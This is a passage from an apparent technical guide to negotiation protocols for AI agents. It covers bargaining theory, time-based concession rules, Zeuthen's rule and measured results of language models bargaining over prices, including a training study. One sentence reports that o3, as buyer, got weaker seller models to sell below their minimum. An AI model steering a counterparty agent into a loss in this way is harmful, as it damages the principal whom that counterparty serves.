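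| Many clauses that depend on each other, and a trusted third party | Single draft, with vote strengths and a limit on overrides | The mediator influences the result by what it drafts |
| All utilities are public | One proposal each, and the highest product wins | Agents gain by misstating their utilities |
| One party probably wants no deal | A large majority, such as four out of five, with a right to opt out | The majority can impose a bad deal on an honest party |
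| Language models, in any of these cases | Free discussion, with typed proposals and votes that a program counts | Evidence comes mostly from agents with a shared goal |

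## What theory predicts when offers are made in turn

Game theorists can work out from a protocol what perfectly rational parties would agree to. Their models of turn-taking, which resemble SAOP, greatly simplify negotiation by assuming that the parties divide a sum of money that can be split in any way, that each knows how much the others lose by waiting, and that nobody makes mistakes. Suppose the landlord offers the warehouse companies a rebate of 100 to divide, and cuts it by 10 per cent after every round without agreement. The *discount factor*, δ, is the share of its value that a deal keeps when agreement comes one round later, which here is 0.9.

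### Working backwards from the last round

Suppose only A and B share the rebate, A proposes first, and there is a single round. B can accept or get nothing, so it should accept any amount above zero, and A can keep almost all 100. With two rounds, B makes the last proposal and could keep all of the 90 that remains by then, so A has to offer B 90 in the first round and keeps 10. With three rounds, A could take the last 81, so B would have to offer A 81 in the second round and keep 9. A can therefore reach agreement in the first round by offering B 9 and keeping 91.

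This method, which solves the last round first and uses each answer to solve the round before, is *backward induction*. It gives the following shares:

| Number of rounds | Last proposer | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | B | 10 | 90 |
| 3 | A | 91 | 9 |
| 4 | B | 18.1 | 81.9 |
| 5 | A | 83.7 | 16.3 |
| 20 | B | 46.2 | 53.8 |
| 21 | A | 58.4 | 41.6 |

The last proposer has the advantage, but it shrinks as the number of rounds grows, because most of the rebate will be gone by the last round of a long negotiation.

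Backward induction rules out empty threats. Suppose there is no last round and B threatens to refuse anything below 80. If A believes this and offers 80, neither gains by changing its own strategy alone, so the pair of strategies is a *Nash equilibrium*. Ray (2006) points out in *Binding Agreements I* that any division can be a Nash equilibrium of this game. But B's threat is empty. If A offered 75, B would do better to accept, because it could expect at most 80 a round later, which is worth 72 now.

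A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* excludes such threats. It is a set of strategies in which each party's plan is its best reply to the others' from every point the talks could reach, including points that won't occur if everyone follows their plan. B's plan to refuse 75 fails this test, unless B made a binding commitment to it before the talks.

### Two parties and no last round

In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein solved the game without a deadline. This game has no last round to work backwards from, but it has only one subgame-perfect equilibrium. Ray gives a short proof that uses two bounds. Let M be the largest share of the sum that a proposer gets in any subgame-perfect equilibrium, and m the smallest.

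1. A party that refuses an offer becomes the next proposer and gets at most M, which is worth δM now. It will therefore accept anything above δM, and the present proposer can be sure of 1 − δM. So m ≥ 1 − δM.
2. A party that refuses can also be sure of m in the next round, so it will not accept less than δm now. So M ≤ 1 − δm.
3. Putting the first bound into the second gives M ≤ 1 − δ(1 − δM), and therefore M ≤ 1/(1 + δ). The same steps in reverse give m ≥ 1/(1 + δ).

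Since M cannot be smaller than m, both equal 1/(1 + δ). The proposer gets 1/(1 + δ), the responder gets δ/(1 + δ), and they agree in the first round. With δ = 0.9, A gets 52.6 and B gets 47.4. B accepts because refusing would also get it 47.4, which is 52.6 per cent of the remaining 90.

Going first matters less when rounds are shorter. If the rebate loses 10 per cent a day and there is one round a day, A gets 52.6. With one round an hour, A gets 50.1. As rounds get shorter still, the deal approaches an equal split, which is also the Nash solution, the deal with the highest product of surpluses.

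This also holds when the parties bargain over something other than money. Let a₁ and b₁ be the utilities of A and B when A proposes, and a₂ and b₂ their utilities when B proposes. A responder gets δ times what it would get as proposer, so b₁ = δb₂ and a₂ = δa₁. Then a₁b₁ = δa₁b₂ = a₂b₂, so the two deals have the same product of utilities. Along the range of efficient deals, this product rises to a peak and then falls, so the two deals lie on either side of the peak. As rounds get shorter, the deals move closer together, so they converge on the peak.

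Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, examine how far the result depends on its assumptions. An agent gets more if it is more patient than the other. If B's discount factor falls to 0.8 while A's stays at 0.9, A gets 71.4 as first proposer. The result changes completely if each round costs a fixed fee, such as a charge for computing, instead of a percentage. If A pays 1 a round and B pays 2, A gets the whole 100. If A pays 2 and B pays 1, A gets only 1. If the fees are equal, any division that leaves A at least its fee is an equilibrium.

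The effect of a walk-away value depends on how the talks can end. Suppose B has another offer worth 30. If B can leave to take it whenever it has refused a proposal, the offer doesn't change the deal, since B would not give up 47.4 for 30. An offer worth 60 would force A to pay B 60. Suppose instead that the landlord may call off the talks at random after any failed round, leaving B with 30 and A with nothing. If that risk is small in each round, and delay does no other harm, A and B split the surplus of 70 equally, and B gets 65. An agent should therefore distinguish a fallback it can choose to take from one it would be left with if the talks collapsed.

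### Three parties: any division is possible

Suppose now that all three companies share the rebate, take turns to propose in the order A, B, C, and must all agree. If there is only one round, the proposer still gets everything, which students are asked to show in an exercise in Rubinstein's (2004) *Problem Set 9 (Extensive Games III)*. If there is no last round, theory no longer predicts a single division, because every division can result from a subgame-perfect equilibrium when δ is at least 1/2. Economists credit this result to Avner Shaked and Herrero. Herrero's 1985 doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics contains a version of the proof.

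The strategies that sustain a division reward whoever rejects a proposal that departs from it. Suppose the division is 5 for A, 5 for B and 90 for C. Okbay (2012), in *One–Memory in Multiperson Bargaining*, sets out Shaked's strategies as a small program with four states. With δ = 0.9, they are:

| State | What every proposer offers (A, B, C) | Least A accepts | Least B accepts | Least C accepts |
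|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed division | 5, 5, 90 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 81 |
| Reward A | 100, 0, 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward B | 0, 100, 0 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Reward C | 0, 0, 100 | 0 | 0 | 90 |

The talks start in the top row. If a proposer asks for more than the current state gives it, the state changes before anyone votes. The new state rewards the first of the other two parties, in alphabetical order, that would get less than 50 under the proposal.

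Suppose A tries to replace the lopsided division with an almost equal one:

1. A proposes 34, 33, 33. It has asked for more than 5, and B would get less than 50, so the state changes to "Reward B".
2. B compares 33 now with 100 in the next round, which is worth 90 now, and rejects.
3. B proposes to keep everything. A and C accept nothing, because the state would stay the same if they refused, and they would get nothing in the next round either.
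4. A ends with 0 instead of 5, so it should not have tried.

To avoid the penalty, A would have to offer each of the others at least 50, leaving nothing for itself. Whoever is offered less than 50 can expect 100 a round later, which is worth at least 50 now if δ is 1/2 or more. The scheme fails with two parties because A could offer B 95, more than the 90 B could gain by waiting. Ray's version for n parties requires δ to be above 1/(n − 1), so the condition is easier to meet in larger groups. Ray adds that the same punishments can sustain wasteful outcomes as well as odd divisions.

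This can happen even when the parties are very impatient. Carvalho (2013), in *Perfect Equilibria in Replies in Multiplayer Bargaining*, describes strategies by the economist Hans Haller that work for any δ when the responders vote at the same time. Each responder accepts only the exact proposal that the current state requires. If each expects the other to reject anything else, neither can change the result by voting differently, so both may as well reject even a proposal that would make them better off. Carvalho shows that these strategies break down if voters occasionally make mistakes, but then constructs more complicated ones that survive mistakes and still support every division. The simultaneous votes that Festen suggests therefore make it easier for a group to get stuck in this way.

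### Ways back to a single prediction

One remedy is to consider only *stationary* strategies, in which a party makes the same proposal whenever it is its turn and judges each offer regardless of what happened earlier. Let the proposer's share be x. If the next party in line refuses, it becomes the proposer and gets x one round later, which is worth δx now, so it must be offered δx. The third party would then be next in line and get δx one round later, so it must be offered δ²x. The shares therefore have the ratio 1 : δ : δ². With δ = 0.9 they are 0.369, 0.332 and 0.299, and they approach an equal split as δ approaches 1.

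Binmore and colleagues object that stationarity not only keeps strategies simple but also makes parties ignore evidence. If A was supposed to offer an equal split but has demanded 60 per cent in every round so far, B must still expect an equal split in the next one. Okbay relaxes the assumption by letting each party remember only the previous round, and proves that the same shares are still the only equilibrium. A one-round memory may suit a hand-written program whose memory the designer can inspect, but it does not suit an agent that can consult a full record of the talks, as language models usually can.

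Assuming stationary strategies does not always lead to a single prediction either. In *Delay, multiplicity, and non-existence of equilibrium in unanimity bargaining games*, Britz, Herings and Predtetchinski (2015) studied a broad class of protocols in which the next proposer can depend on who rejected the last offer. Some of these have no stationary equilibrium in which the parties act without randomising. In others, the parties agree only after a delay, or more than one outcome remains possible as they become very patient.

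The four warehouse contracts illustrate the problem. Suppose each company's surplus shrinks by 10 per cent a round. If everyone expects Q in the next round, B rejects S, because a surplus of 3 now is less than 90 per cent of 20. If everyone expects S, C rejects Q, because 5 is less than 90 per cent of 40. So Q and S are both stationary equilibria, and the outcome depends on what the parties expect of one another. Binmore and colleagues show that even with two parties, any division of a dollar is an equilibrium if they can divide it only into whole cents and δ is above 0.99.

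The stationary outcome may also be some way from the Nash solution. In an example from *Multilateral non-cooperative bargaining in a general utility space* (Kultti and Vartiainen, 2009), two parties divide a sum, and a third must also consent and takes its turn to propose, though its own payoff is the same in any sensible deal. As rounds get shorter, the first party's share approaches one third and the second's two thirds, although the Nash solution is an equal split. The shares differ because the second party proposes one round after the first, while the first has to wait two rounds after the second. Kultti and Vartiainen prove that stationary outcomes do approach the Nash solution when the range of efficient deals is smooth, so that the parties can always trade small gains and losses.

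The other remedy is to change the protocol. Krishna and Serrano (1996), in *Multilateral Bargaining*, let a party leave with a share it accepts while the others bargain over the rest. Suppose A proposes 34, 33, 33 again, and C accepts and leaves with 33. If B refuses, only A and B remain, and the two-party result applies to the remaining 67. As the next proposer, B would get 52.6 per cent of that, or 35.3, which is worth 31.7 now. B does better to accept 33, and there is no longer a third party to help reward a refusal.

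In equilibrium, each responder's share y must equal what it could get by refusing after the other responder had left with y. This gives y = δ(1 − y)/(1 + δ), so y = δ/(1 + 2δ). With δ = 0.9, the proposer gets 0.357 and the others get 0.321 each. Suh and Wen (2003), in *Multi-Agent Bilateral Bargaining and the Nash Bargaining Solution*, also get a single equilibrium by splitting the talks into a series of two-party sessions. After each session, one party leaves with an agreed share.

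A party that leaves early must be sure of getting its share even if the others never agree. This is hard to arrange when, as with the warehouse, there is no deal without all three parties. The prediction of a single outcome also depends on everyone seeing the whole proposal. In *Multilateral Negotiations with Private Side-Deals* (Baliga and Serrano, 2001), responders learn only their own shares, and several outcomes become possible again.

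*A Bargaining Game with Proposers in the Hot Seat* (2021) studies a different change, in which a rejected proposer risks exclusion from the rest of the talks while the responders lose nothing. Each party's expected share is then uniquely determined, and the party that proposes last in the order gets the most. The rule does not guarantee a quick agreement, because there is also an equilibrium in which every proposal fails.

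### What a known deadline does

A known last round also restores a single prediction, provided the parties vote one after another. Suppose there are three rounds and C proposes last. C could take everything in the third round, so B would have to offer C 90 per cent of the sum in the second. In the first round, A therefore offers C 81 per cent and B 9 per cent, and keeps 10 per cent. With a fourth round, A proposes last and gets 82.9 per cent, while B gets 9 per cent and C gets 8.1 per cent.

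In general, the last proposer gets a bonus of δ^(T−1) times the sum, where T is the number of rounds, on top of what it gets for its earlier turns. With 30 rounds and δ = 0.9, the bonus is less than 5 per cent, and the shares are 35.3, 31.8 and 32.9, close to the stationary ones. The size of the bonus depends on how much of the deal's value is lost between the first round and the last, not on how many rounds there are. Software can exchange a thousand offers with almost no loss. If each round reduces the value by one ten-thousandth and there are 1,000 rounds, the bonus is 90 per cent of the total.

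When the last round is known in advance, the agent that proposes in it has little reason to concede early. Random stopping removes this advantage, but many equilibria remain, because a constant risk that talks will end after each round works much like a discount factor.

### Random proposers and majority votes

In 1989 David Baron and John Ferejohn published a model of legislative bargaining that has become the standard way to compare voting rules. In each round a lottery picks one party to propose how to divide a sum, and the others vote. If the proposal fails, the sum shrinks and a new lottery follows.

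With three parties and stationary strategies, each party expects a third of the sum before a round starts, because all three have the same prospects. A responder that helps to defeat a proposal can therefore expect δ/3, which is 0.3 when δ is 0.9, so it accepts any share of at least that size. Under unanimity the proposer has to give 0.3 to each of the others and keeps 0.4. Under a two-of-three majority it gives 0.3 to one of them and nothing to the other, and keeps 0.7.

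Before the first lottery, each party expects one third under either rule. Majority rule makes the result much riskier, since a party has a one-in-three chance of getting nothing. As in the turn-taking game, other equilibria exist when strategies can depend on earlier moves.

In Miller and Vanberg (2013), *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, 48 students at Oxford played this game in groups of three. They divided £20, which shrank by 10 per cent after each failed proposal. Half the students played under majority rule and half under unanimity. Each played 15 games for money, with new partners each time. The model predicts that every first proposal will pass, but 87 per cent passed under majority rule and 70 per cent under unanimity.

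Under unanimity, 99 per cent of proposers claimed between 31 and 40 per cent for themselves, but only 11 per cent of them claimed the predicted 38 to 40. Under majority rule, about half of the first proposals in the opening game were equal three-way splits. By the last ten games, more than three quarters of proposals gave one person nothing, as the model predicts. But the person whose vote the proposer needed got 42 per cent on average, well above the predicted 30.

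*Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* reports that larger groups also reject more first proposals. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* cites a theoretical result that, when the sum to divide may grow, a group deciding by majority may settle when it would be better to wait, while one that must be unanimous would not.

A higher walk-away value helps a party under unanimity but can hurt it under majority rule. *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values* (Miller, Montero and Vanberg, 2017) changes the model so that talks may collapse after any failed vote, in which case each party gets its own walk-away value. Suppose the values are 0, 0 and 50 out of a sum of 100, and talks continue after a failed vote with probability 2/3. Under unanimity, the parties can expect 16.7, 16.7 and 66.7, since each gets its walk-away value plus a third of the surplus.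 Under majority rule, they can expect 37.5, 37.5 and 25. The third party would demand the most for its vote, so the others leave it out, and it can expect only half of its walk-away value.

Miller and colleagues then tested similar cases with 240 students in Bilbao. Under unanimity, the player with the highest walk-away value got the most, as predicted. Under majority rule, the others left that player out more often, but the player's average payoff was clearly lower only in the most unequal case. First proposals passed 77 to 79 per cent of the time under majority rule and 30 to 46 per cent under unanimity.

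### Private values and deals that fail

In most of these models, rational parties agree in the first round. Real parties often take longer or fail to agree, partly because they do not know how much a deal is worth to each other. An agent in a weak position can act as if it were strong, so a strong one may have to hold out to prove that it is not bluffing. Binmore and colleagues show that games with this uncertainty usually have many equilibria, because the theory does not settle what a party should conclude from a move it did not expect.

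Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no protocol can fully solve this problem. Their theorem concerns a buyer and a seller whose private values come independently from continuous, overlapping ranges, so that neither knows in advance whether a trade is worthwhile. No protocol can then meet all of the following conditions when both sides act in their own interest:

- they trade whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does;
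- neither side expects to lose by taking part;
- no outsider adds money.

For example, suppose an item costs the seller either 0 or 80 and is worth either 20 or 100 to the buyer. All four combinations are equally likely, and each side knows only its own figure. Trade is worthwhile in three of the four cases, with gains of 20, 100 and 20, so the average gain over all four is 35.

Suppose a protocol achieves trade in all three cases. A buyer with a value of 100 can claim a value of 20. It will then trade only when the cost is 0, which is half the time, but it will pay at most 20 on average, because a buyer with a true value of 20 would otherwise refuse to take part. The false claim earns at least 80 half the time, or 40 on average, so the protocol has to leave an honest high-value buyer with at least 40. Similarly, a seller with a cost of 0 can claim a cost of 80, so an honest low-cost seller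 also needs at least 40.

The buyer has the high value half the time, and the seller has the low cost half the time, so the protocol must give each of them 20 on average. That totals 40, but trade produces only 35 on average. Either an outsider pays the missing 5 or some worthwhile trades must fail. With a fixed price of 20, for example, the two sides trade whenever the cost is 0 but miss the gain of 20 when the cost is 80 and the value is 100.

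The loss can be much larger than in this example. Myerson and Satterthwaite found that if both values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, the best possible protocol produces a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 25. It captures about 84 per cent of the possible gains. Xie's two agents missed a sale because they estimated the same value differently, and better data could have prevented that. The failures in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem occur even when each side knows its own value exactly, and better bargaining programs cannot eliminate them as long as the values stay private and the agents act only for their own side.

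### What a designer can infer

The models are most useful for finding out whom a rule favours. Once a designer knows who benefits from the order of turns, the right to make the last proposal or a cost per message, they can randomise or equalise that advantage. This works even if the agents are not perfectly rational, provided they respond to incentives in roughly the predicted direction, as the students did when they learned to leave one person out under majority rule.

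The exact shares that theory predicts are a poor guide to what an agent should offer. In Miller and Vanberg's experiment, responders under unanimity rejected 64 per cent of the offers that were exactly at the predicted level, so an agent that offered people only the equilibrium share would have lost most of its deals. Agents built by different companies may not follow the equilibrium either, and an equilibrium strategy is a best reply only if the others also play theirs.

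A designer cannot assume that three patient agents will reach a fair deal because two would. When all three must agree and there is no deadline, the theory allows both an equal split and a split of 5, 5 and 90 out of 100. Agents that reach fair deals in a test may do so only because they share an expectation that other agents would not share. The strategies that sustain a lopsided deal need only four states, so keeping the agents simple does not rule one out.

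Small details of a protocol can also change its results. Binmore and colleagues describe a model that has a single equilibrium if a party can leave only after refusing an offer itself. The model has several equilibria if a party can leave as soon as the other side has refused, as when a dealer makes a final offer by telephone. A protocol with an "end negotiation" message must therefore specify exactly when an agent may send it.

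The models predict which deal calculating parties would reach, not which deal is just, a question Binmore and colleagues expressly leave aside. If a designer wants the warehouse companies to end with Q because it has the highest product of surpluses, the protocol has to be designed to reach Q directly, for instance through a mediator or a rule for choosing among proposals, because taking turns will not reliably produce it.

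## Making proposals and counter-proposals

The shares that theory predicts are a poor guide to what to offer, so most agents instead follow a simple rule of asking for a lot at first and lowering their demands according to a formula. Language models are harder to predict, but researchers can measure their opening demands and how fast they concede.

### What the agent needs before its first offer

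The principal has to give the agent a utility for each option, a walk-away value, and limits on what it may offer or reveal. A limit is different from a walk-away value. For example, a ten-year lease may be worth 60 to A but still need approval from A's board, in which case the agent must not offer it on its own.

*A Service-Oriented Negotiation Model between Autonomous Agents*, by Sierra, Faratin and Jennings, uses the example of a system for the telecoms company BT, in which agents for several departments and outside firms arrange the work of preparing a quote for a customer. The customer-service agent hires a firm to check the customer's credit and bargains with it over the price, quality, completion time and penalty for breaking the contract. Each agent has a deadline and, for each issue, a range of acceptable values and a function that scores them from 0 to 1.

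### Conceding as time runs out

In the most widely used rules, the agent's next offer depends on how much time has passed. For a buyer whose acceptable prices run from *min* to *max*, Sierra and colleagues use

offer = min + α(t) × (max − min), with α(t) = κ + (1 − κ) × (t/T)^(1/β)

Here T is the deadline, κ sets the opening offer and β sets the shape of the curve. A seller uses 1 − α(t) in place of α(t). At the deadline α equals 1, so each side offers its walk-away price.

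Suppose a buyer will pay between £0 and £20 and opens at £10, which makes κ 0.5. Its later offers depend on β:

| β | Offer at half time | Offer after 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | £10.31 | £15.90 |
| 1 | £15.00 | £19.00 |
| 2 | £17.07 | £19.49 |

Researchers call an agent with β below 1 a *Boulware* agent, after Lemuel Boulware, a General Electric executive known for making unions one offer and refusing to change it. An agent with β above 1 is a *conceder*. Sierra and colleagues also give an exponential formula. When β is small, an agent using it waits even longer to concede than an agent using this one.

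An agent can use the same curve to lower a target utility instead of raising a price. It then offers a contract that meets its current target. This method works for any number of issues.

### The warehouse talks under different curves

Time t runs from 0 to 1, and the companies' utilities are divided by 100. Each agent's target at time t is 1 − √t, the curve for β = 2, but never less than 0.45. The agent accepts any contract that meets its target and offers the one that meets it by the smallest margin. If no contract meets the target yet, the agent waits.

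Only Q and S can get all three signatures, and the table shows when each agent becomes willing to sign them. The last column is for a stubborn C with the target 1 − t⁵ (β = 0.2).

| Contract | A | B | C, with 1 − √t | C, with 1 − t⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| S | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.68 |

A contract can pass once all three agents are willing to accept it. If they all use 1 − √t, they settle on Q, which becomes possible at t = 0.25, just before S would at t = 0.27.

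If C alone uses 1 − t⁵, A and B reach the bottom of their range long before C concedes much. By then both are offering S, which C accepts at about t = 0.68. C's utility rises from 50 to 85, while A's falls from 60 to 50 and B's from 65 to 48.

The scale causes part of that wait. C values its favourite contract at only 0.85, so its agent rejects even S until its target falls to that value. The designer can avoid this by starting each target at the value of the agent's best contract and lowering it to 45 at the deadline. With the same two curve shapes, the companies then settle on Q at t = 0.77, or on S at t = 0.84 if C holds out.

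Neither A nor B gains by holding out alone, because Q is already the best contract for each of them that all three would accept. If only A uses 1 − t⁵, they still settle on Q, but at t = 0.83. But B can protect itself against a stubborn C by being equally stubborn. Q then becomes possible at t = 0.871, just before S at 0.877, so they settle on Q.

The result is the same if all three hold out with 1 − t⁵: they agree on Q at t = 0.87. But in a three-minute negotiation, S now becomes acceptable to all three only just over a second after Q. Programs that make a hundred offers a second would find Q in time. Language models that need several seconds for each message could easily miss that interval, and then the first agent to propose Q or S would decide the outcome.

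Even more stubborn agents may reach no deal. Suppose all three use 1 − t⁵⁰ under SAOP, with a limit of 60 turns. The last offer that can succeed comes on turn 58, when A's target is still 0.82. A offers P, the others refuse, and each company is left with 45.

### Conceding because of resources or the other side's moves

A buyer negotiating with several sellers can be more patient with each of them. Sierra and colleagues model this by adjusting the buyer's deadline. The time left is a fixed allowance multiplied by the number of sellers still negotiating and divided by the average number of messages exchanged with each. With an allowance of ten minutes, four sellers and five messages each, the buyer has eight minutes left. If two sellers drop out and the other two conversations reach ten messages, the buyer has two minutes left and concedes much faster.

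*Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents* (Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, 1998), the journal version of this work, adds a formula that depends on how much of a resource is left: α = κ + (1 − κ) × e^(−resource). If the resource is the number of sellers, the buyer who opened at £10 offers £10.18 when there are four sellers and £13.68 when there is one. These rules would do little for the warehouse companies, because all three must sign, so none can be replaced, and the only resource that runs down is time.

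An agent can also copy the other side's concessions. Suppose the buyer has offered £10 and then £12, and the seller has come down from £25 to £23. A buyer that copies the amount raises its offer by £2, to £14. One that copies the proportion multiplies £12 by 25/23 and offers £13.04. A third type of agent copies the average change over several offers, which makes it less sensitive to a single odd move.

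Copying the other side's concessions protects an agent from giving away much more than it receives, but two agents that do this can negotiate forever if neither concedes. Sierra and colleagues prove that two agents with overlapping price ranges will agree if both follow time-based rules with the same deadline, but there is no such guarantee for two copiers.

An agent can combine the rules by taking a weighted average of the prices they give. If the time-based rule gives a seller a price of £24 and the copying rule gives £23, a seller that gives the time-based rule three times the weight asks £23.75. The weights can also change during the talks, so that an agent relies on the copying rule at first and on the time-based rule towards the end.

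Sierra and colleagues' model, which they describe as one for many parties, consists of several two-party conversations that influence one another. This suits a buyer with four possible sellers, but it does not specify how an agent should respond when two others must sign the same contract and only one of them has conceded.

### Zeuthen's rule for who concedes next

Concession curves determine how fast an agent concedes, but not whose turn it is to concede. Under Zeuthen's rule, the agent that would lose the smaller fraction of its surplus by accepting the other's proposal must concede. Zeuthen, a Danish economist, based the rule in 1930 on how much risk of failure each side can bear.

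Suppose B will sign either Q or S, A proposes Q, and C proposes S. A's surplus is 15 under Q and 5 under S. If A insists on Q and C never gives way with probability *p*, A's expected surplus is 15 × (1 − *p*), which exceeds 5 when *p* is below 2/3. C's surplus is 40 under S and 5 under Q, so insisting is worthwhile for C when the probability that A never gives way is below 7/8. C can bear more risk, so A should concede.

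These two thresholds, or risk limits, are the fractions that the rule compares. The agent with the lower limit does not have to concede everything. It is usually advised to make the smallest concession that leaves the other agent with the lower limit, so that the other agent must concede next.

A's limit is lower than C's exactly when the Nash product, which is A's surplus multiplied by C's, is lower under A's proposal than under C's. Here the product is 15 × 5 = 75 for Q and 5 × 40 = 200 for S. The agent whose proposal has the lower product always concedes, so two agents that follow the rule move towards the deal with the highest product. The economist John Harsanyi pointed this out in 1956.

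The rule does not work if three agents apply it in pairs. B and C would also settle on S, because the product of their surpluses is 100 under Q and 120 under S. C would therefore win both negotiations, although the product of all three companies' surpluses is higher under Q. Each pair ignores what the third company stands to lose. The agents could avoid this by requiring the one whose proposal has the lowest three-way product to concede, which here would be C. But they would need to know everyone's surpluses, and C has a good reason to misstate its own.

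### Working out the others' priorities

An agent rarely knows the others' utilities, but it can infer something about them from the others' offers. An agent that concedes step by step tends to offer contracts in the order in which it likes them. In the talks where everyone uses 1 − √t, C's agent offers S first, R from t = 0.20 and Q from 0.25, so the others can tell that C prefers S to R and R to Q. An observer who knew the curve could calculate that R is worth 55 to C, because C switched to R when C's target reached 0.55.

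The calculation goes wrong if the observer assumes the wrong curve. Suppose C is using 1 − t⁵ and still refuses Q at t = 0.6. If A's agent believes that C is using 1 − √t, it will conclude that Q is worth less than 45 to C and that only S is possible. In fact, Q is worth 50 to C. A stubborn agent looks just like one that has little room to concede, which is another reason why holding out can benefit an agent.

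When contracts have several issues, a common way to estimate the other agent's priorities is to count how often it changes each issue, on the assumption that it concedes last on the issues that matter most to it. Suppose A's agent has seen ten offers from C. From one offer to the next, C kept the same site all nine times, the same rent six times and the same lease length three times. A's agent gives each issue a starting weight of one third, adds 0.1 each time the issue stayed the same, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. The estimated weights are 0.44 for the site, 0.33 for the rent and 0.23 for the lease length. More elaborate methods keep a list of possible priorities and adjust the probability of each after every offer.

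These estimates help an agent find trades. Suppose A gives the site a weight of 0.5 and the lease length 0.2, while another company gives them weights of 0.2 and 0.5. If A gives up 40 points on the lease length and gains 16 on the site, its utility stays the same. If the other company gains 40 points on the lease length and loses 16 on the site, its utility rises by 16.8. An agent without an estimate might have offered the reverse trade.

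With three parties, an agent needs to estimate the preferences of each of the other two separately, and a trade that pleases one may harm the other. It also has to account for what both learn from its offers.

### How language models bargain over a price

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed measurements of how language models make offers. In its tests, a buyer and a seller bargained over one item, each with a private walk-away price. The models acted through *tool calls*, typed messages that a program outside the model carries out. They had separate commands for making an offer, answering one, sending a message, looking up past prices and quitting, so only a price in an offer command was binding.

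The seller opened with a listing price, and the buyer and seller then took turns making offers for at most ten rounds. In one illustration, a used laptop is worth at least $900 to the seller and at most $1,200 to the buyer. The seller asks $1,400, the buyer offers $950, the seller comes down to $1,150, and the buyer goes up to $1,050. The seller accepts, and each side gains $150.

The researchers tested five models: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek-V3. Every model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 products, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. For 400 of the products, the buyer's limit was above the seller's, so both sides could gain from a deal. The table shows the average results for those products. Surplus share is the fraction of the total gain that a model captured when it made a deal.

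| Model | Share as buyer | Share as seller | Deals as buyer | Deals as seller | Opening price as seller, as a multiple of its minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% | 98.0% | 95.6% | 3.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% | 96.7% | 91.7% | 2.06 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% | 94.0% | 95.2% | 2.07 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 49.6% | 94.4% | 92.1% | 1.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% | 86.4% | 94.9% | 2.14 |

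o3 had the largest share and the highest deal rate in both roles, although a tough negotiator might be expected to get better terms but fewer deals. As a seller, it asked for about three times its minimum and then gave up 55 per cent of its remaining margin in each round, a faster concession rate than any other model's. If its minimum was $100, it would typically have asked $304, then $192, then $141. GPT-4.1 conceded slightly more slowly, but because it opened lower, it would have asked less in all three rounds, at $207, $151 and $125. As a buyer, o3 conceded more slowly than any other model.

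As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest and ended talks earliest, yet closed the fewest deals. Bergemann and colleagues conclude that being accommodating does not even help to secure agreement, but their evidence is from one model in one role, and the same model closed 94.9 per cent of its deals as a seller.

The evidence that high openings cause good results is also weaker than it looks in the table. Only o3 opened unusually high, and it may have been a better negotiator in other ways. As a seller, Gemini 2.5 Pro got nearly as much as o3 from an ordinary opening by conceding slowly and talking for longer, though it also closed the fewest deals in that role. All five models had the same instructions, which recommended ambitious openings and gradually smaller concessions, so the test measured how well they carried out that advice and did not compare it with other strategies.

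The results depended heavily on the opponent. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash got only 11.6 per cent of the surplus against o3, while o3 got 61.8 per cent against DeepSeek-V3. The weaker buyers also did worse on cheap items, where there was less room for a deal. Flash's share rose from 17 per cent on the items with the lowest buyer limits to 30 per cent on those with the highest, while o3's stayed between 44 and 50 per cent. When no worthwhile deal existed, o3 as a buyer got some weaker sellers to sell below their minimum.

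People seem to adjust their concessions to the situation more than language models do. *LLM Rationalis?* compared the concession curves of human negotiators and four language models, including in cases where one side had much more power. The people adapted, while the models opened at the extremes of the range of possible deals regardless of how strong their position was. An agent with a weak fallback may therefore need a rule outside the model to set its opening offer.

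### Training a model to make better offers

Bergemann and colleagues also tried to teach bargaining to two small open models, the 8-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. They first trained each model to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1, a larger model, had played against itself. Then they used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries many negotiations and training strengthens the behavior that earned high rewards. In this stage, each model always negotiated against GPT-4.1.

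The table gives the results against GPT-4.1 on items where a worthwhile deal existed. Each cell shows the deal rate, then the surplus share, then their product, which the researchers used to rank the larger models.

| Model and role | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, buyer | 70% × 22% = 16 | 86% × 41% = 35 | 70% × 20% = 14 |
| 8B, seller | 80% × 33% = 26 | 70% × 61% = 43 | 78% × 32% = 25 |
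| 14B, buyer | 97% × 23% = 23 | 72% × 45% = 32 | 96% × 22% = 21 |
| 14B, seller | 97% × 39% = 38 | 49% × 58% = 29 | 99% × 40% = 40 |

Imitation taught the models to hold out for better terms, and they got a much larger share. The product also rose in three of the four cases, but the 14B seller lost half its deals. Reinforcement learning then reversed nearly all of these changes. The gains from imitation also held against o3-mini, which the models had not faced in training. On the items with the lowest buyer limits, the 8B buyer's share against o3-mini rose from 1.8 to 31.5 per cent.

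The researchers blame the reward. It added nothing for walking away from a bad deal or for accepting one at a loss, so it did not distinguish between the two, and closing a deal was the only way to earn more. That explains why the models became more likely to agree, but it does not fully explain why they gave up surplus. The reward also rose with the share they captured, and in three cases they would have earned more of that part of the reward if their behaviour had not changed. The points for well-formed commands and consistent offers, which made up most of the possible reward, may also have contributed.

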